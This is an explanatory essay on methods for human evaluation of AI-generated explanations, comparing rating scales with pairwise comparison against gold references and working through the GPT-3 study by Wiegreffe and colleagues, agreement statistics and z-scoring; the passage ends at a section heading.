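# Designing human evaluation of machine-generated explanations: rating scales and pairwise comparison with a gold reference

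## What is judged, and what a study may want to claim

In a human evaluation of machine-generated explanations, people judge the reasons a language model gives for an answer. Researchers run these studies to compare systems and to learn whether any of them is fit for use. An explanation here is free text, written by a model or a person, that gives the reason the answer to a question is right. An item is a question together with its answer, and an evaluator is a person who judges explanations.

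*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical item from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The question is "What is the result of applying for job?", and the right choice out of five is "being employed". Online workers had written explanations for these questions in two earlier projects. The explanation in CoS-E, the older collection, is "being employed applying for job", which is barely grammatical. The one in ECQA, a later collection meant to fix the faults of CoS-E, is "Applying for a job is followed by attending interview which results in being employed", plus a remark that the other options may not follow. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, produced "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome."

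All three evaluators preferred GPT-3's explanation to the one from CoS-E, and two of them preferred it to the one from ECQA. The second result is a little odd, because the ECQA worker named the interview as a step between applying and being employed, whereas GPT-3's text restates the answer and adds that it is a good thing. The two evaluators may have preferred GPT-3's smoother grammar, but a choice alone doesn't record the reason for it.

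### Why word overlap will not do

A cheaper method would be to replace the evaluators with a program that measures how closely the model's text matches the human one. The best-known such measure is BLEU, which came out of machine translation. It calculates the share of words in the model's text that also occur in the human text, and does the same for two-, three- and four-word sequences. It then combines these shares into one score and lowers the score if the model's text is too short.

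In the job item, GPT-3's explanation has 14 words, of which 11 occur in the ECQA text but only 5 in the CoS-E text, so its score depends heavily on which worker's sentence is used as the reference. The sentence "Applying for a job is followed by attending interview which results in less sleep" supports a wrong answer, yet 12 of its 14 words occur in the ECQA text. So do 11 of its 13 two-word sequences, compared with 6 of 13 for GPT-3's explanation.

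The same thing happens on whole datasets. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained a Google model to explain its answers and scored it on CoS-E. They also carefully wrote some explanations themselves as a human benchmark. These got a BLEU score of 0.51 out of 100, while the model's got 5.17. They attributed this to the human texts in CoS-E, many of which are poor or nonsensical (for a question about what one fills with ink to print, the dataset's explanation is "health complications"). The model had probably learned the quirks of those texts, which careful writers would not reproduce.

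Correlations with human judgment are low too. In *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explanations of answers about images, the best automatic metric had a rank correlation of 0.293 with human scores for 3,566 generated explanations. On one of the datasets, BLEU had no significant correlation with the human scores. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) reports that on ECQA, BLEU tracked evaluators' votes on grammar fairly well but diverged from their votes on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. *Rank, Don't Generate* (2026), on explanations for product recommendations, also argues that a high overlap score mostly reflects shared style. It adds that language models used as evaluators can come closer to human judgment, though their verdicts change with the wording of the prompt and have their own biases.

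In one counter-example, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal problems in German law, BLEU correlated at 0.70 with human grades on 45 solutions. But the graders used a rubric built on the same reference solution that BLEU used, so they were partly grading closeness to that solution. Few explanations have a model solution of this kind. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) argue that similarity to a reference becomes less reliable as the task becomes more open-ended, and "why does applying for a job lead to employment?" is quite open-ended. The systems in the older studies are long out of date, but better systems don't solve this problem, because a system that writes better has more ways to differ from the reference.

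### The two designs

People can judge explanations in two main ways. In an absolute rating, the evaluator sees one explanation and scores it on a fixed scale, which may have seven points, five, or only two. A yes-or-no judgment of whether the explanation is good enough as a whole is a judgment of its acceptability. In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two explanations of the same item side by side and chooses the better one or, if the study allows it, calls a tie. Researchers usually summarize the results as a win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins, but readers cannot interpret it unless the researchers state how they counted ties.

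The rival text in a comparison can be a gold reference or a baseline. A gold reference is a human-written explanation, such as "Being employed applying for job", that the researchers treat as the standard for the item, whatever its real quality. A baseline is the output of another system, usually an older or simpler one. The evaluator's screen may look identical in both cases, but a system that beats a gold reference has beaten one particular person's sentence, written under whatever instructions and pay that person had, rather than another machine's output. Researchers can also give a gold reference an absolute rating, like any other text. Narang and colleagues did so by asking five evaluators whether each explanation supported the answer and going by the majority.

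Both designs are about a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, worked out how to turn choices between pairs into positions on a scale. His specimens included handwriting and children's drawings as well as weights and shades of grey. Thurstone started from the fact that the same observer, shown the same pair twice, does not always choose the same way. The impression that a specimen makes therefore varies around a typical value, and how often people prefer one specimen to another depends on how far apart the typical values are:

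$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two positions, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much each impression varies, and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions (a judge in a generous mood may think better of both texts). The term $x_{12}$ is the observed share of preferences converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. If the two impressions vary equally and independently, the right-hand side simplifies to about $1.41\,x_{12}$, in units of their common $\sigma$. A text that wins 75% of its comparisons is then about 0.95 units above its rival, and one that wins half of them is level with it.

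Thurstone's law of comparative judgment assumes that the observer never answers "equal", so a study of explanations that offers a tie option departs from it. The law's zero point is also arbitrary, since Thurstone picks one specimen and sets its position to zero. Comparisons therefore determine the distances between texts but don't show where on the scale a text becomes good. *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* soon applied the law to handwriting specimens and found the results internally consistent.

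Rating scales owe their familiar form to Rensis Likert, who was measuring attitudes. Earlier attitude scales needed a separate group of judges to assign a value to each statement before anyone could use it. In 1932 Likert dropped the judges and had people mark how far they themselves agreed with each statement. *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction* reports that numbering the answers 1 to 5 gave totals that correlated at 0.99 with totals from a much more laborious scoring method. Those totals covered a whole set of statements, and Likert used the word "scale" only for the whole set. In research on generated text, a "Likert scale" is often a single question with numbered answers, without the averaging over many questions.

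Researchers who built programs to write weather reports, translations or image captions adopted both methods, asking readers to rate texts for fluency and accuracy or to choose between the outputs of two systems. Researchers began using these methods on explanations later. In 2020, Narang and colleagues used only a yes-or-no rating, and in 2021 Wiegreffe and colleagues used both methods on GPT-3's explanations.

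### Four claims

Gehrmann and colleagues observe that picking the best model is a different job from finding out how good that model is, and that most evaluation practice serves only the first. For explanations it helps to divide things further. A study may want to claim that:

- system A explains better than system B;
- the system explains as well as people do;
- its explanations are good enough to use;
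- it fails in some particular respect, for instance by repeating the answer without giving a reason.

These claims need different evidence, because one can be true while another is false. In ratings that Narang and colleagues collected on 100 items from CoS-E, evaluators approved 30% of the model's explanations and 16% of the gold references. By that count the model explained better than the people who wrote the dataset, but it still failed on 70% of the items, and nobody would want to use it. On a set of movie reviews, where the explanation was a passage taken from the review, evaluators approved 94% of the model's explanations and 99% of those by people. The model did slightly worse than people on this task, but a developer might reasonably use it anyway.

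The claim about people is also ambiguous, because "people" may mean the workers who wrote the gold references or people who are trying hard and know how to explain. Narang and colleagues had both kinds of human text for CoS-E, the dataset's explanations and their own, but their evaluators rated only the dataset's.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

None of the four claims is about what went on inside the model. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces a reader, and faithful to the extent that it reflects what led the model to its answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) and points out that a plausible explanation may merely sound reasonable.

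Evaluators who read an explanation, alone or beside another, can judge whether it is plausible, but they cannot see the computation behind it. Researchers do not observe the model's decision process directly either. They test faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the existing tests do not suit models' explanations of their own answers. Narang and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2020 that their model might just make up something reasonable-sounding.

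Faithfulness is hardly at issue in the job item. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct answer along with the question, because evaluators in pilot runs had marked explanations down whenever they disagreed with the answer. Since GPT-3 did not choose "being employed" itself, its sentence can only be a more or less convincing case for that answer, not an account of how GPT-3 chose it.

### How far evaluators agree

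If plausibility lies with the reader, then readers may differ, and studies usually collect several judgments of each explanation and report how well they agree. The common measure is Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement that the researchers observe, $D_o$, with the disagreement they would expect if chance had dealt out the same judgments, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. Negative values point to systematic disagreement.

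In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers, Meg and Owen, each mark ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six, so the observed disagreement $D_o$ is 0.40. Together they use 0 fourteen times and 1 six times. Two of those twenty marks drawn at random differ with probability $2 \times 14 \times 6 / (20 \times 19)$, or 0.442. Alpha is then $1 - 0.40/0.442$, about 0.095, which means their agreement is barely better than chance even though they agree on six items out of ten.

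The correction can be severe when one answer dominates. Suppose two evaluators both accept nine explanations out of ten and disagree on the tenth. They agree 90% of the time, but $D_o$ and $D_e$ are both 0.10, so alpha is 0. *RedactionBench* (2026), which uses alpha for judgments about which words in a document to black out, justifies the correction by noting that when nearly every word is safe, someone who always answers "safe" will agree with everyone else on most words. Similarly, if a strong model's explanations are nearly all acceptable, a low alpha may only mean that the explanations differed little.

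On scales with more than two points, alpha also depends on how the researcher weights small disagreements. For one table of judgments by four observers, Krippendorff gets 0.743 if every mismatch counts fully, 0.815 if the values are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as equally spaced, so that a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5. Researchers who report alpha for a rating scale should state which version they used.

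A low alpha shows that evaluators disagreed, but not why. Suppose three evaluators give yes-or-no judgments of ten explanations. Two of them agree on all ten, accepting six and rejecting four, and the third disagrees with them on four. If the third evaluator is clicking carelessly, and rejects two explanations that the others accept and accepts two that they reject, alpha is 0.46. If the third evaluator instead reads carefully but rejects any explanation that only restates the answer, as four of the six accepted ones do, alpha is 0.48. A researcher who saw only alpha could not tell whether the study needed a new evaluator, as in the first case, or had found something about the explanations, as in the second.

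Wiegreffe and colleagues report alphas between 0.2 and 0.5 for their comparisons and read them as a sign that the task is subjective. Their evaluators had passed qualifying exams, which gives that reading some support but does not rule out carelessness. Subjective disagreement is also a problem for Thurstone's law. Thurstone thought it safe to extend the law from one observer to a group only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against some element of the specimen. In the second version above, the group is split in this way over whether restating an answer counts as explaining it. Hiring more evaluators would help measure the split more precisely but would not resolve it.

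## One study that used both designs: GPT-3 explanations against crowdsourced ones

Wiegreffe and colleagues posted their study in December 2021 and published a fuller version in July 2022. For the same items, people both compared GPT-3's explanations with gold references and rated the two kinds of text separately, so the two designs' results can be compared. GPT-3 is now a very old model, and its win rates no longer matter to anyone choosing a system.

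The researchers prompted GPT-3 to write explanations rather than training it to. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 worked examples, each with a question, its answer and an explanation, followed by a new question, its correct answer and the word "why?". GPT-3 then wrote an explanation, taking the most probable next word at each step. The test items were 250 questions from CommonsenseQA and 250 from SNLI, a dataset in which the reader decides whether the second of two sentences is true, false or undecided given the first. In one SNLI item, the first sentence describes a man with an oven mitt who is about to cook meat in a kitchen, and the second, "A man is cooking something to eat", is true. GPT-3's explanation was "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat."

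### Where the references came from

The two sets of references for CommonsenseQA differ greatly. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, CoS-E, mainly to help a model answer questions. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to highlight the relevant words in a question and add a brief explanation, with only one worker per question. Workers could not submit explanations of fewer than four words, and the researchers later replaced formulaic ones, but they acknowledged that many of the rest were noisy. For the question "A cat can't talk, but a cat can what?", with the answer "meow", the CoS-E explanation is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal".

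Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues built ECQA, described in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, by hiring a firm whose writers saw all five answer choices. The writers had to give at least one fact for the right choice and at least one against each wrong choice, then join these facts into a paragraph. The paragraphs average 49.5 words, compared with 6.8 for CoS-E. Three judges compared the two collections on 100 items and thought ECQA better overall in 92% of judgments and CoS-E better in 0.3%. The judges also scored how well each text refuted the wrong choices. Nobody had asked the CoS-E workers to do this, but that alone can hardly explain such a wide margin.

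The references for SNLI come from *e-SNLI* (2018), which reports that 6,325 Mechanical Turk workers wrote them. The workers were told to make each explanation understandable by itself, and the researchers had 11% of the explanations rewritten because they followed a template. The workers had an incentive to be brief, and for pairs where the second sentence is true they often gave only part of the reason. Even so, *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) found that human explanations generally helped programs classify such sentence pairs more than explanations from four newer language models did.

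Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations in *Teach Me to Explain* and found that researchers use them as extra training data, as examples for a model to imitate, and as the ground truth for judging a model's explanations. Rajani and colleagues used CoS-E in the first two ways and suggested that it could also help evaluate a model's reasoning.

### What the evaluators saw

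Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each item. The workers were based in five mainly English-speaking countries and had passed an exam on judging explanations, plus a second one for SNLI. They saw the question and its correct answer, and were told to pretend that this answer was right even if they disagreed, because disagreement with the answer had spoiled judgments in the pilot runs. Other researchers had dealt with this problem by keeping only the items that the model answered correctly. Wiegreffe and colleagues thought that this could make explanations look better than they are, and supplying the answer let them keep all 250 items.

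They also hid the other answer choices. Some CommonsenseQA questions have more than one defensible answer, partly because the people who wrote the wrong choices were trying to make them tempting. The researchers themselves had struggled to judge an explanation fairly when another choice looked just as good.

Hiding the answer choices from evaluators probably hurt ECQA. Its explanation for the cat question begins "A cat can meow but cannot see the king", and goes on to dismiss sleeping all day, shedding fur and living many years. "See king" was one of the wrong choices, but evaluators saw only the question and "meow", so the mention of a king probably confused them. The researchers acknowledge that there may be a slight bias against ECQA.

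Later evidence suggests that this is only part of the explanation. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) asked evaluators which of the answer choices each explanation supported, so they could see the choices. On a scale of one to five, explanations from GPT-3.5, a successor of GPT-3, averaged 3.20, those from ECQA 3.05 and those from CoS-E 1.89. ECQA scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 even though evaluators found that nearly all ECQA explanations contrasted the right answer with the others and hardly any of GPT-3.5's did. But GPT-3.5 was a better model than the one in the 2021 study, so these results don't establish how large ECQA's handicap was there.

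### The comparisons

In the comparison task, the evaluator chose the explanation that better explained the answer, ignoring minor grammar and spelling mistakes. Three boxes below the texts let evaluators tick "Both equally good" or "Both equally bad" if they could not choose, or mark their vote as close if they had chosen but found the two similar. In the first version of their paper, Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the outcome as a five-point scale with "both equal" in the middle and a weak preference on either side. Close votes therefore seem to count as wins in the published percentages, and only the two "equally" boxes as ties.

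Evaluators made three rounds of comparisons with each set of references. In the first, GPT-3's worked examples came from the same dataset as the references. In the second, the researchers wrote the explanations in those examples. In the third, GPT-3 wrote four more explanations for each item, with some randomness in the choice of words. A smaller model, which the researchers had trained on yes-or-no judgments of acceptability, then picked the most promising of the five.

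| Reference | GPT-3 version | GPT-3 preferred (%) | Tie (%) | Reference preferred (%) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | dataset examples | 44.8 | 34.9 | 20.3 | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | researchers' examples | 78.9 | 13.9 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | filtered | 93.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.25 |
| ECQA | dataset examples | 34.4 | 12.9 | 52.7 | 0.2 |
| ECQA | researchers' examples | 45.7 | 9.7 | 44.5 | 0.4 |
| ECQA | filtered | 70.1 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 0.05 |
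| e-SNLI | dataset examples | 24.8 | 11.6 | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| e-SNLI | researchers' examples | 40.7 | 9.7 | 49.6 | 0.2 |
| e-SNLI | filtered | 43.2 | 6.9 | 49.9 | 0.14 |

These are percentages of the 750 individual judgments in each round, not of the 250 items. A win rate of 70.1% therefore does not mean that GPT-3 had the better explanation for 70.1% of the questions.

In the first round against CoS-E, more than a third of the judgments were ties. These are hard to interpret because the published tables merge "both good" with "both bad", although the evaluators recorded which they meant. I would guess from the texts alone that quite a few were "equally bad". The tables can't confirm this, but GPT-3 did copy the faults of its examples, including the misspelled phrase "rivers flow trough valleys", which appears ten times among the CoS-E examples.

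How ties are counted also affects the main claim. The researchers say that with their own examples in the prompt, GPT-3's explanation was at least as good as the human one more than half the time on all three datasets. This is barely true for e-SNLI, where wins and ties add up to 50.4%. By the same method, the e-SNLI reference was at least as good as GPT-3's explanation 59.3% of the time.

Only the examples in the prompt changed between the first round and the second; the model and the items stayed the same. GPT-3's win rate rose by 34 points against CoS-E and by 16 against e-SNLI. Evaluators also compared GPT-3's explanations directly across prompts. They preferred those prompted with the researchers' examples over those prompted with CoS-E examples in 79.6% of judgments. The figure was 74.7% for ECQA and 42.4% for e-SNLI (with 26.8% ties). *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language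 Prompts* (2021), from about the same time, found GPT-3's explanations less plausible than the human ones, which fits the first-round results for ECQA and e-SNLI. GPT-3's win rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a few dozen better examples can reverse which explanations evaluators prefer.

Filtering helped GPT-3's explanations a lot against the two CommonsenseQA references but hardly at all against e-SNLI, where the share of judgments favoring the reference did not fall. The researchers note that the filter replaced GPT-3's first choice for 156 CommonsenseQA items but only 91 SNLI items, and that good candidates were scarcer for SNLI.

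The filtered comparison with ECQA has the most striking win rate and the worst agreement, an alpha of 0.05. The alpha of 0.25 against CoS-E is less worrying, because GPT-3 won nearly every judgment and evaluators would have agreed most of the time by chance. The ECQA judgments were more varied. If win, tie and loss are treated as three categories, two judgments drawn at random from the whole set would disagree 46% of the time, and an alpha of 0.05 means that two evaluators of the same item disagreed about 44% of the time. (These percentages are approximate, because the researchers used the five-point scale.) The evaluators favored GPT-3 overall but did not agree on which items it had won. The 70.1% win rate is therefore evidence of this group's overall preference, but it cannot be used to identify the questions that GPT-3 explained better.

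The alphas may even slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers replaced an evaluator's judgments if that person worked unreasonably fast or if removing the judgments raised alpha substantially. This filtering can remove a careful but strict evaluator along with the careless ones.

### The seven ratings

A pairwise comparison does not show whether evaluators cared about anything beyond smooth grammar, so Wiegreffe and colleagues also had evaluators rate individual explanations on seven attributes. The evaluators rated all three sets of references and the first-choice explanations GPT-3 gave when prompted with the researchers' examples.

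Evaluators first saw the explanation without the item it explained. They were asked whether the explanation was generally false, sometimes or partially true, generally true, or impossible to judge without more information. Their answer was used to rate both factuality, meaning how true the explanation was, and generality, which here meant that the evaluator could judge its truth at all. They were then asked whether the explanation was grammatical. They could not change these answers after submitting them.

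The evaluator then saw the question and its answer for the first time and decided whether the explanation added any fact, information or reasoning that they did not already contain. If it did, the evaluator judged whether the new information was relevant to justifying the answer, which the researchers report as support for the answer. If it was relevant, the evaluator also decided whether there was too little of it, enough or too much. For SNLI, evaluators judged support even if they had found no new information. Acceptability, the seventh attribute, was rated in a separate run.

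A yes counts as 1 and a no as −1. Factuality also has a score of 0 for partial truth. For the amount of information, −1 means too little, 0 means enough and 1 means too much, so 0 is the best score.

| Attribute (mean score) | GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | CoS-E | ECQA | GPT-3, SNLI | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Factuality | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
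| Grammar | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| New information | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Support for the answer | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Amount of information | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Acceptability | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

GPT-3 did very well on grammar and generality, beating all three sets of references. It did worse than ECQA and e-SNLI on new information and support for the answer, although its deficit against ECQA on support is statistically significant only at a loose threshold. The job item is typical of these results.

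Because the questions were conditional, the scores for support and amount cover different shares of the two collections. An explanation that merely repeats the answer gets a low score for new information and is then not scored for support or amount. The mean for amount is based on 78 of the 250 explanations for CoS-E and on 239 for ECQA. The CoS-E mean of −0.5 therefore excludes most of the explanations that say the least, and it would probably have been lower if raters had scored the amount for every explanation.

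Agreement on single attributes was erratic. Alpha was −0.01 for the grammar of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, but this is harmless because nearly every answer was "yes". For the acceptability of ECQA explanations, alpha was 0.04 and the answers were split, with a mean of 0.1, or about 55% "yes". Agreement on whether an ECQA explanation was acceptable was therefore barely above chance. Perhaps only some evaluators forgave the remarks about answer choices they could not see, but the published figures cannot confirm this.

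The ratings on the six narrower attributes, which included truth, grammar and information, also barely reflected a large difference in acceptability. In the first version of the paper by Wiegreffe and colleagues, which had no acceptability ratings for the references, GPT-3's explanations and e-SNLI's looked nearly identical, and the researchers described them that way. In the final version, evaluators accepted about 85% of the e-SNLI explanations and about half of GPT-3's.

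Acceptability correlated most with grammar (0.31) and least with new information (0.05). The researchers conclude that no single attribute explains what people accept, which seems right, but the low figure for new information may be peculiar to this study. Brassard and colleagues found that new information was by far the best predictor of their overall ratings. They also had GPT-3.5 repair the fluency of some CoS-E explanations. This raised the share that evaluators called well written from 34% to 72%, but the overall rating only from 1.89 to 2.06, so bad grammar was evidently not the main problem with CoS-E.

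### How many explanations were acceptable

All three evaluators accepted only 46.3% of GPT-3's first-choice explanations for CommonsenseQA and 31.5% of those for SNLI. At least two of the three accepted 77.9% and 51.0%, respectively.

The gap shows how much the result depends on the threshold. If each evaluator independently had a 75% chance of accepting any CommonsenseQA explanation, the rate implied by a mean of 0.5, all three would accept 42% of them, not far below the actual 46.3%. So the finding that less than half were acceptable comes largely from requiring unanimity among people who often disagree. For SNLI, the same calculation gives 12.5%, well below the actual 31.5%, because evaluators agreed much more about which explanations were good.

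The acceptability task was also partly comparative, because GPT-3's first choice appeared on a page with its four other explanations of the same item, and evaluators ticked all the ones they found adequate. The four others were mostly weaker (all three evaluators accepted 25.1% of them for CommonsenseQA and 11.3% for SNLI), so the first choice may have looked better by comparison. The references seem to have appeared one to a page, judging by the number of tasks the researchers report. The instructions were also lenient, since an explanation counted as acceptable if any part of it was sufficient, even when the rest was nonsense.

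### The two sets of results side by side

The next table puts the second round of comparisons next to the acceptance rates implied by the rounded means.

| Reference | GPT-3 preferred | Reference preferred | GPT-3 accepted | Reference accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 78.9% | 7.2% | about 75% | about 5% |
| ECQA | 45.7% | 44.5% | about 75% | about 55% |
| e-SNLI | 40.7% | 49.6% | about 50% | about 85% |

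Someone who read only the comparisons would conclude that GPT-3's explanations are far better than those in CoS-E, as good as those in ECQA and nearly as good as those in e-SNLI. They would probably also think that GPT-3 is about equally good at both tasks, since its win rates against the two better references, ECQA and e-SNLI, are only five points apart.

The ratings alone give a different picture. They show that GPT-3 writes clean sentences that often add nothing. Evaluators accepted its explanations more often than those of ECQA but much less often than those of e-SNLI, and GPT-3 did clearly worse on SNLI than on CommonsenseQA. The ratings also show that its win over CoS-E means little, because evaluators rejected about 95% of the CoS-E explanations.

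The two designs agree on CoS-E, where the difference is very large. For ECQA, the pairwise comparison is a tie, but GPT-3 has a clear lead in the ratings. Evaluators may value ECQA's additional facts when they compare its paragraph with a short, thin sentence, but find them excessive when they read the paragraph alone. That would fit ECQA's high scores for both new information and too much information. But evaluators had near-zero agreement on whether ECQA's explanations were acceptable, so its 55% acceptability rate is a weak basis for any theory. For e-SNLI, the order is the same in both designs, but the size of the gap differs.

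Filtering widens the gap between the pairwise and acceptability results. The filtered explanations won 93.5% of judgments against CoS-E, but all three evaluators accepted only 59.9% of the filter's choices for CommonsenseQA. Choosing whichever of the five explanations GPT-3 gave the highest probability would have yielded 52.0%. For SNLI, the acceptance rates were 38.7% with the filter and 32.0% with GPT-3's probabilities. A developer who wanted to show these explanations to the public would need the acceptance rates, which can't be inferred from the 93.5% win rate.

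### What each design cost

Wiegreffe and colleagues aimed to pay $15 an hour. A comparison took about 30 seconds and paid $0.12, and a full questionnaire took about a minute and paid $0.25. A page of five acceptability judgments paid $0.20.

With 250 items and three evaluators, comparing the system's explanations with one set of references costs $90. Rating one set of explanations costs $187.50, so rating both the system's explanations and the references costs $375. The reference ratings can be reused, so rating a new version of the system costs another $187.50, regardless of how many references the task has. Each further comparison costs another $90. For CommonsenseQA, which has two references, the two designs then cost almost the same, at $180 for comparisons and $187.50 for ratings. Rating acceptability alone is much cheaper, at $30 for 250 explanations shown five to a page. These figures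 exclude the platform's fees and the qualifying exams, which paid $2.25 and $1.25.

### Explaining answers that GPT-3 got wrong

Every prompt had given GPT-3 the correct answer, so the researchers also checked whether it explained better when it could answer the question itself. When they gave it the same questions without the answers, it got 50.8% right on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, and 46% on SNLI, where guessing gives 33%.

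The ratings hardly differed between items GPT-3 answered correctly and items it got wrong. Mean acceptability was 0.5 for both groups on CommonsenseQA, and on SNLI it was slightly higher for the items GPT-3 got wrong (0.1 against −0.1). The main exception was support for the answer on CommonsenseQA, which was 0.7 for items answered correctly and 0.3 for the others, so evaluators noticed some difference in how well the reasons fitted, but it did not affect their overall acceptability ratings.

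The researchers concluded that GPT-3's explanations were not faithful enough for real use, and advised against deploying them. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3 could not have found the answer itself in about half the cases where its explanation was acceptable.

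## Building a rating task

Wiegreffe and colleagues had to decide what to ask raters about GPT-3's explanations, in what order, and how many answers to allow. They then had to summarize hundreds of judgments in a few numbers. Other researchers have made these choices differently, and the choices can affect the results as much as the explanations do.

### Which attributes to rate

There is no standard list of qualities to rate in generated text. A survey of 165 papers, cited by Gehrmann and colleagues, found 204 names for the qualities under evaluation. The survey reduced these to 71 criteria and found that "fluency" had been used for 15 of them. More than half of the 478 questions examined came without a definition of the quality, so two papers that both report fluency scores may have measured different things.

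Research on explanations has the same problem. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, asked evaluators about informativeness, meaning how relevant the information is to understanding the reasoning, and clarity, meaning how clearly the text expresses its ideas. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, considered including clarity in their list but dropped it because every definition they found was too vague. Their objection is fair, because an evaluator who sees only the word "clarity" has to guess whether it refers to the wording or the reasoning. For example, "Applying for a job can result in being employed" is clearly worded but unclear as a reason.

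Researchers should choose what to ask raters mainly by the claim the study is meant to support. If they suspect that a system repeats the answer without giving a reason, they should ask raters whether it does, because a score for general quality would hide the problem. They can usually leave out grammar. GPT-3 already had a near-perfect grammar score in 2021, and a question that every explanation passes costs money without helping to distinguish between them. Researchers should also track the length of explanations, since Gehrmann and colleagues report that ratings of summaries on several qualities, including informativeness, correlate with summary length.

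Applying precise definitions can be expensive. In one protocol that Gehrmann and colleagues describe, evaluators looked for factual errors under detailed rules and agreed well, but checking each 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30.

### One task or several

An evaluator who scores several attributes on one page may let one score affect the next, as when bad spelling lowers the score for relevance. Gehrmann and colleagues cite experiments in which the scores for different attributes became less correlated when researchers collected them in separate tasks. However, separate tasks require people to read each text again for each attribute. With 250 explanations, three evaluators and five attributes, that means 3,750 readings instead of 750.

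Some of the correlation between ratings of different attributes is real, since a text too garbled to follow can't be very informative either. Asking the questions in stages and locking each answer, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did, is a cheaper compromise than running a separate task for every attribute. Researchers can then run a separate task only for the attribute that matters most.

### How a perception becomes a score

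Statisticians usually model a rating in two steps. As in Thurstone's law, the evaluator first forms an impression of quality that varies a little each time. The evaluator then reports a category according to where the impression falls among a set of personal thresholds. If $q_i$ is the quality of explanation $i$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the noise in evaluator $j$'s impression, the evaluator reports category $k$ when

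$$\tau_{j,k-1} < q_i + \varepsilon_{ij} \le \tau_{j,k}$$

A five-point scale has four thresholds, with nothing below the first category or above the last. If the noise follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of category $k$ is

$$P(k) = \Phi(\tau_{j,k} - q_i) - \Phi(\tau_{j,k-1} - q_i)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the curve that lies below $x$.

Take two invented evaluators, Ruth and Tomas, who perceive quality identically. Ruth's thresholds are at 1, 2, 4 and 6, and those of Tomas, who is stricter, are at 2, 4, 6 and 8. Without noise, they would score four explanations like this:

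| Explanation | Perceived quality | Ruth's score | Tomas's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 4 |

With noise, Ruth would give explanation C a 4 about 68% of the time, and Tomas would give it a 3 just as often. They never agree on a score in the table, although they see the same thing. Krippendorff's alpha for the scores in the table is −0.12 if every mismatch counts the same and 0.71 if the scale points are treated as equally spaced.

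### What z-scoring repairs

The usual remedy is to standardize each evaluator's scores. The researcher subtracts the evaluator's own mean and divides by the evaluator's own standard deviation:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j}{s_j}$$

Ruth's mean is 3.5 and Tomas's is 2.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1.12. Their z-scores are therefore identical, at −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Two evaluators' z-scores also match if one spreads scores more widely than the other, as long as the spacing is in proportion.

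Converting each rater's scores to z-scores can't correct for uneven thresholds. Suppose Tomas requires a quality of 8 for a 4 and 9.5 for a 5. He then scores the four explanations 1, 2, 3 and 3, and his z-scores are −1.51, −0.30, 0.90 and 0.90. He saw that D was better than C but gave both a 3, so no later calculation can recover the difference from his scores.

Z-scoring can also erase a real difference. Suppose Ruth rates only system A's explanations and gives them 5, 5, 4 and 4, while Tomas rates only system B's and gives them 3, 3, 2 and 2. Both sets become 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the systems tie. System A may be better, or Tomas may just be strict, and the ratings alone don't show which. If each evaluator rates some of both systems but in unequal proportions, z-scoring removes part of the difference.

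The solution to differences in strictness is to give every evaluator the same number of explanations from each system, drawn from items of similar difficulty. A strict evaluator then lowers every system's scores about equally, so z-scores are less necessary for comparing systems. Researchers who want to claim that explanations are good enough should avoid z-scores, because they give every evaluator a mean of zero and so discard the labels' meaning.

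### How many points

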